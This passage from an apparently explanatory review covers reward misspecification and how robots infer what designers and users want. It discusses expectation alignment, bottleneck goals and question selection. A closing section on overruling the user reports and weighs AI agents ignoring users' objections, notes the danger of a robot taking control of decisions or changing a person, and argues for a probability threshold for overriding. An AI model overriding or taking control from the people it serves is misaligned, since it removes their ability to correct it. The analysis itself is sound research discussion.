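Their model of designers' mistakes is also simple, and they leave systematic biases to future work. One such bias is a false belief about the dynamics, which the formula can handle only if the robot knows what the designer believed. Suppose the designer thinks the ledge is slippery and writes a reward that sends the robot on the detour. The robot compares two explanations, that the designer has no objection to the ledge itself or that it does 11 points of damage. Set β = 0.5 and let half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to each route. If the robot puts the true, dry map into $\tilde M$, the written reward multiplies the odds of the second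 explanation over the first by about eight. If it puts in the slippery map the designer had in mind, the odds are multiplied by only 1.03, because both explanations predict the detour.

### Expectations behind the reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, drop the idea of a single true reward. In their account, a person starts with expectations about which places the robot will visit and how often, then writes a reward that would lead the robot to meet them in the environment as she understands it. The reward is *misspecified* if some policy that maximises it in the real environment breaks one of those expectations. The robot has to satisfy the expectations or recognise that it can't.

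Theorem 1 shows that sometimes no reward can meet a person's expectations in both the real environment and the one she believes in. In the proof, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person believes the reverse. Any reward that gets the robot to the safe state in the environment she believes in makes it press the unsafe switch in the real one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that inverse reward design can't solve the problem, because it looks for one reward that fits both environments.

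This example depends on how the paper defines a reward. Each reward is assigned to an action in a state, and the robot can't act once it has reached an end state, so only the switches can be rewarded. If the person could reward arrival at the safe state, the same reward would work in both environments.

Rewards for places can still fail in other cases. Suppose someone wants a robot to visit both the kitchen and the study, and thinks it will pass through the kitchen and then stay in the study. The study must then be worth more per step than the kitchen, or the robot may never leave the kitchen. But if the robot actually passes through the study and stays in the kitchen, the kitchen must be worth more. No pair of scores for the two rooms meets both conditions. A reward for moving from one room to the other would work in both cases. The theorem is therefore a good reason to reward outcomes in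 enough detail, but a weaker reason to give up on true rewards altogether. For example, the mistaken person's own reward works in both versions of the ledge map.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm assumes that the robot already knows the person's believed dynamics and that she expects it to maximise her reward perfectly. It then works as follows:

1. Find every state that no optimal policy visits in the person's version of the environment. She might want the robot to avoid any of these.
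2. Find every state that all optimal policies visit in her version. She might want the robot to visit any of these.
3. Look for a policy in the real environment that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second.
4. If there isn't one, ask her about a state that gets in the way ("Do I need to avoid this?"), update the lists and try again.

The robot solves each of the first three steps as a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. (As printed, the condition for visiting a state only requires a frequency of at least zero, which every policy meets, so a working version needs a small positive threshold.)

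The experiments tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with simulated users who had false beliefs. The table shows the largest grid of each kind.

| Grid | What the user gets wrong | Cells | Questions asked | Expectations broken by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway | 121 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 121 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
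| Four rooms | Which doors the robot can use | 144 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where the difficult terrain is | 121 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 81 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The numbers are averages. By design, the algorithm breaks no expectations, and it needed few questions compared with the number of cells. The comparison method was a simplified version of inverse reward design that skipped the inference over rewards and couldn't ask questions, so the last column doesn't show how the full method would perform. Another method that asks questions solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit.

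On the ledge map, the algorithm would never ask a question. The mistaken person's reward leads to the detour in her version of the environment, so the algorithm lists the ledge as a place to avoid. The robot can avoid it in reality too, so it takes the detour and loses 4 points. The algorithm tries to meet expectations without checking whether they rest on a false belief. If something blocked the detour, the robot would ask whether it has to avoid the ledge, and she might well say yes because she thinks it is slippery. The simulated users in the tests, by contrast, always gave the right answer.

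*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement to know the person's exact beliefs. It focuses on goals that people leave unsaid because they seem unavoidable. For example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the city centre, and may be looking forward to seeing them. The fastest route is underground, so the tourist would see neither.

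Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every successful route passes through it. Bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, not how likely they are, so even an infinite set of possible beliefs about probabilities reduces to a finite number of cases. Their robot collects the bottlenecks from every version of the environment the person might have in mind, works out which it can visit on one trip, and asks about the rest only if it needs to. It chooses questions to minimize the expected number of further questions. This would help the tourist but not the mistaken person. She knows that both routes exist, so neither the ledge nor the detour is a bottleneck for her, and the robot would again have nothing to ask.

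### Correcting the belief or improving the question

The robot could tell the mistaken person that the ledge is dry. She doesn't have to believe it fully for her choice to change. If she thinks the chance of a fall is x, the ledge is worth 8 − 110x to her and the detour is worth 4, so she will prefer the ledge once her estimate drops from the original 10% to below about 3.6%. The news wouldn't change the gardener's choice, so an explanation, like the railing in an earlier section, can be used to test whether someone has a mistaken belief or a different objective, as well as to correct the mistake.

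It works less well on beliefs that people don't easily give up. Gong and Zhang assume that watching the agent doesn't easily change what people believe. They say this is reasonable for deep-seated biases but not when someone lacks information. The robot's own information may also be out of date. For example, the person may have seen water on the ledge that morning, in which case the robot's belief needs correcting.

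A robot can calculate how much it would gain by asking the person a question. Suppose it thinks the mistaken person and the gardener are equally likely, and it is meant to serve whichever one it has. Crossing is worth 8 for the mistaken person and −3 for the gardener, an average of 2.5, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth 4. If it could find out for certain which person it has, it would average 6. Now suppose it asks whether the ledge is slippery, the question from an earlier section. The mistaken person says yes 80% of the time and the gardener 20%. After a yes, crossing is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = 5.8 on average, so the robot crosses. After a no, it takes the detour. One imperfect answer therefore raises its average from 4 to 4.9 on every later trip.

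*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies how to choose questions when people have overlooked something. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. Using an earlier method, the robot sorts the features of the task into those its teacher demonstrated well, those the teacher neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it seemed to learn about the second, and assumes that the third have weights near zero. When it then picks the comparison it expects to be most informative, that comparison automatically concerns the neglected features. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

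In simulation, discarding the misleading lessons improved the result by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard methods. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one kitchen scene. In a study with 12 people, the better starting point and the explanations each made the rewards significantly more accurate, and they worked best together. People found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, but they didn't significantly prefer any version overall.

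The study gave participants their objectives and told the robot which feature the teaching had neglected, so it tested the questions under favourable conditions. Explanations also had a drawback in the simulations. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, accuracy peaked after a few questions and then fell, because answers about a single feature don't show how to trade it off against the others. One participant similarly complained of not knowing how much priority to give the highlighted feature.

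This method addresses inattention, not false beliefs. If the robot asked the mistaken person to concentrate on how close it gets to the edge, she would choose the detour with even more confidence. Asking more precisely about her preferences would only refine the robot's estimate of the wrong reward. The robot needs to ask about the ledge itself, or show her a plan where her belief makes no difference, such as one with a railing.

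### Overruling the user

Gong and Zhang accept that their agent will sometimes ignore what users want, which they call "a necessary cost to pay in many scenarios". Their reason, given in an earlier workshop paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, is that biased feedback can pull an agent away from its design purpose, with severe consequences. But if the robot uses r_A to overrule the gardener, it ignores a correct objection because the designer didn't know about the seedlings, and the gardener has to live with the damage. Gong and Zhang say that a deployed system should explain to users why it is ignoring them, which would at least give the gardener a chance to object. They also acknowledge that someone could misuse the method to make agents ignore people on purpose.

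There is a good argument for sometimes overruling people. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that serve a person who knows what she wants but makes random errors in her orders. One robot always obeys. The other uses all her past orders to estimate what she wants, then does whatever is best according to that estimate. If its model of her is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average, and if she ever makes errors, it does strictly better at some point. The more errors she makes, the larger its eventual advantage over the obedient robot, but the longer it takes to learn.

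The result depends on that correct model. If the robot's list of features leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient, but in that analysis it still does better than one that always obeys. On the ledge, a robot that considers only goals, falls and moves, with a penalty for each move, can find no reward that makes the detour best. It therefore overrules both the mistaken person and the gardener every time. If its list also includes being on the ledge, it can find a reward that explains the order, and a robot that always adopts the best-fitting reward obeys them both at first.

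Milli and colleagues use this as a warning sign. A robot of that kind should follow almost every first order, so one that would disobey from the beginning is probably missing a feature. They recommend erring towards obedience until the models improve. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reach a similarly cautious conclusion about methods that assume people choose their actions to teach the robot. They prove that when a robot may be wrong about this, interpreting people as simply acting on what they want is more robust.

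Armstrong and Mindermann point to a more serious danger in the case for disobedience, which is that an argument for ignoring an occasional bad order can also justify taking control. A robot that maximises its estimate of an irrational person's preferences expects to gain by taking decisions away from her altogether, since she would make some of them badly. It might even gain by changing her into someone who pursues the estimated reward perfectly.

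The robot would do better to rely on its own evidence about the environment and on the user for what matters. It could then overrule the mistaken person about the ice without overruling the gardener about the plants. In practice, it often can't tell whether a disagreement is about facts or values, and even when it can, an ethical question remains. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it has negligible effects on their health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the truth. Telling them the truth first would avoid part of the dilemma, because the AI would not need to overrule those who changed their minds.

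When the robot can't ask or explain, the right amount of deference depends on what each mistake would cost. Taking the detour for the mistaken person loses 4 points, and crossing against the gardener's wishes loses 7. If p is the probability that the objection comes from a false belief, crossing is better when

$$8p - 3(1-p) > 4$$

The robot should therefore overrule the objection only if it is more than 64% sure that the person is mistaken. If crossing did 110 points of damage instead of 11, the robot would need to be more than 96% sure.
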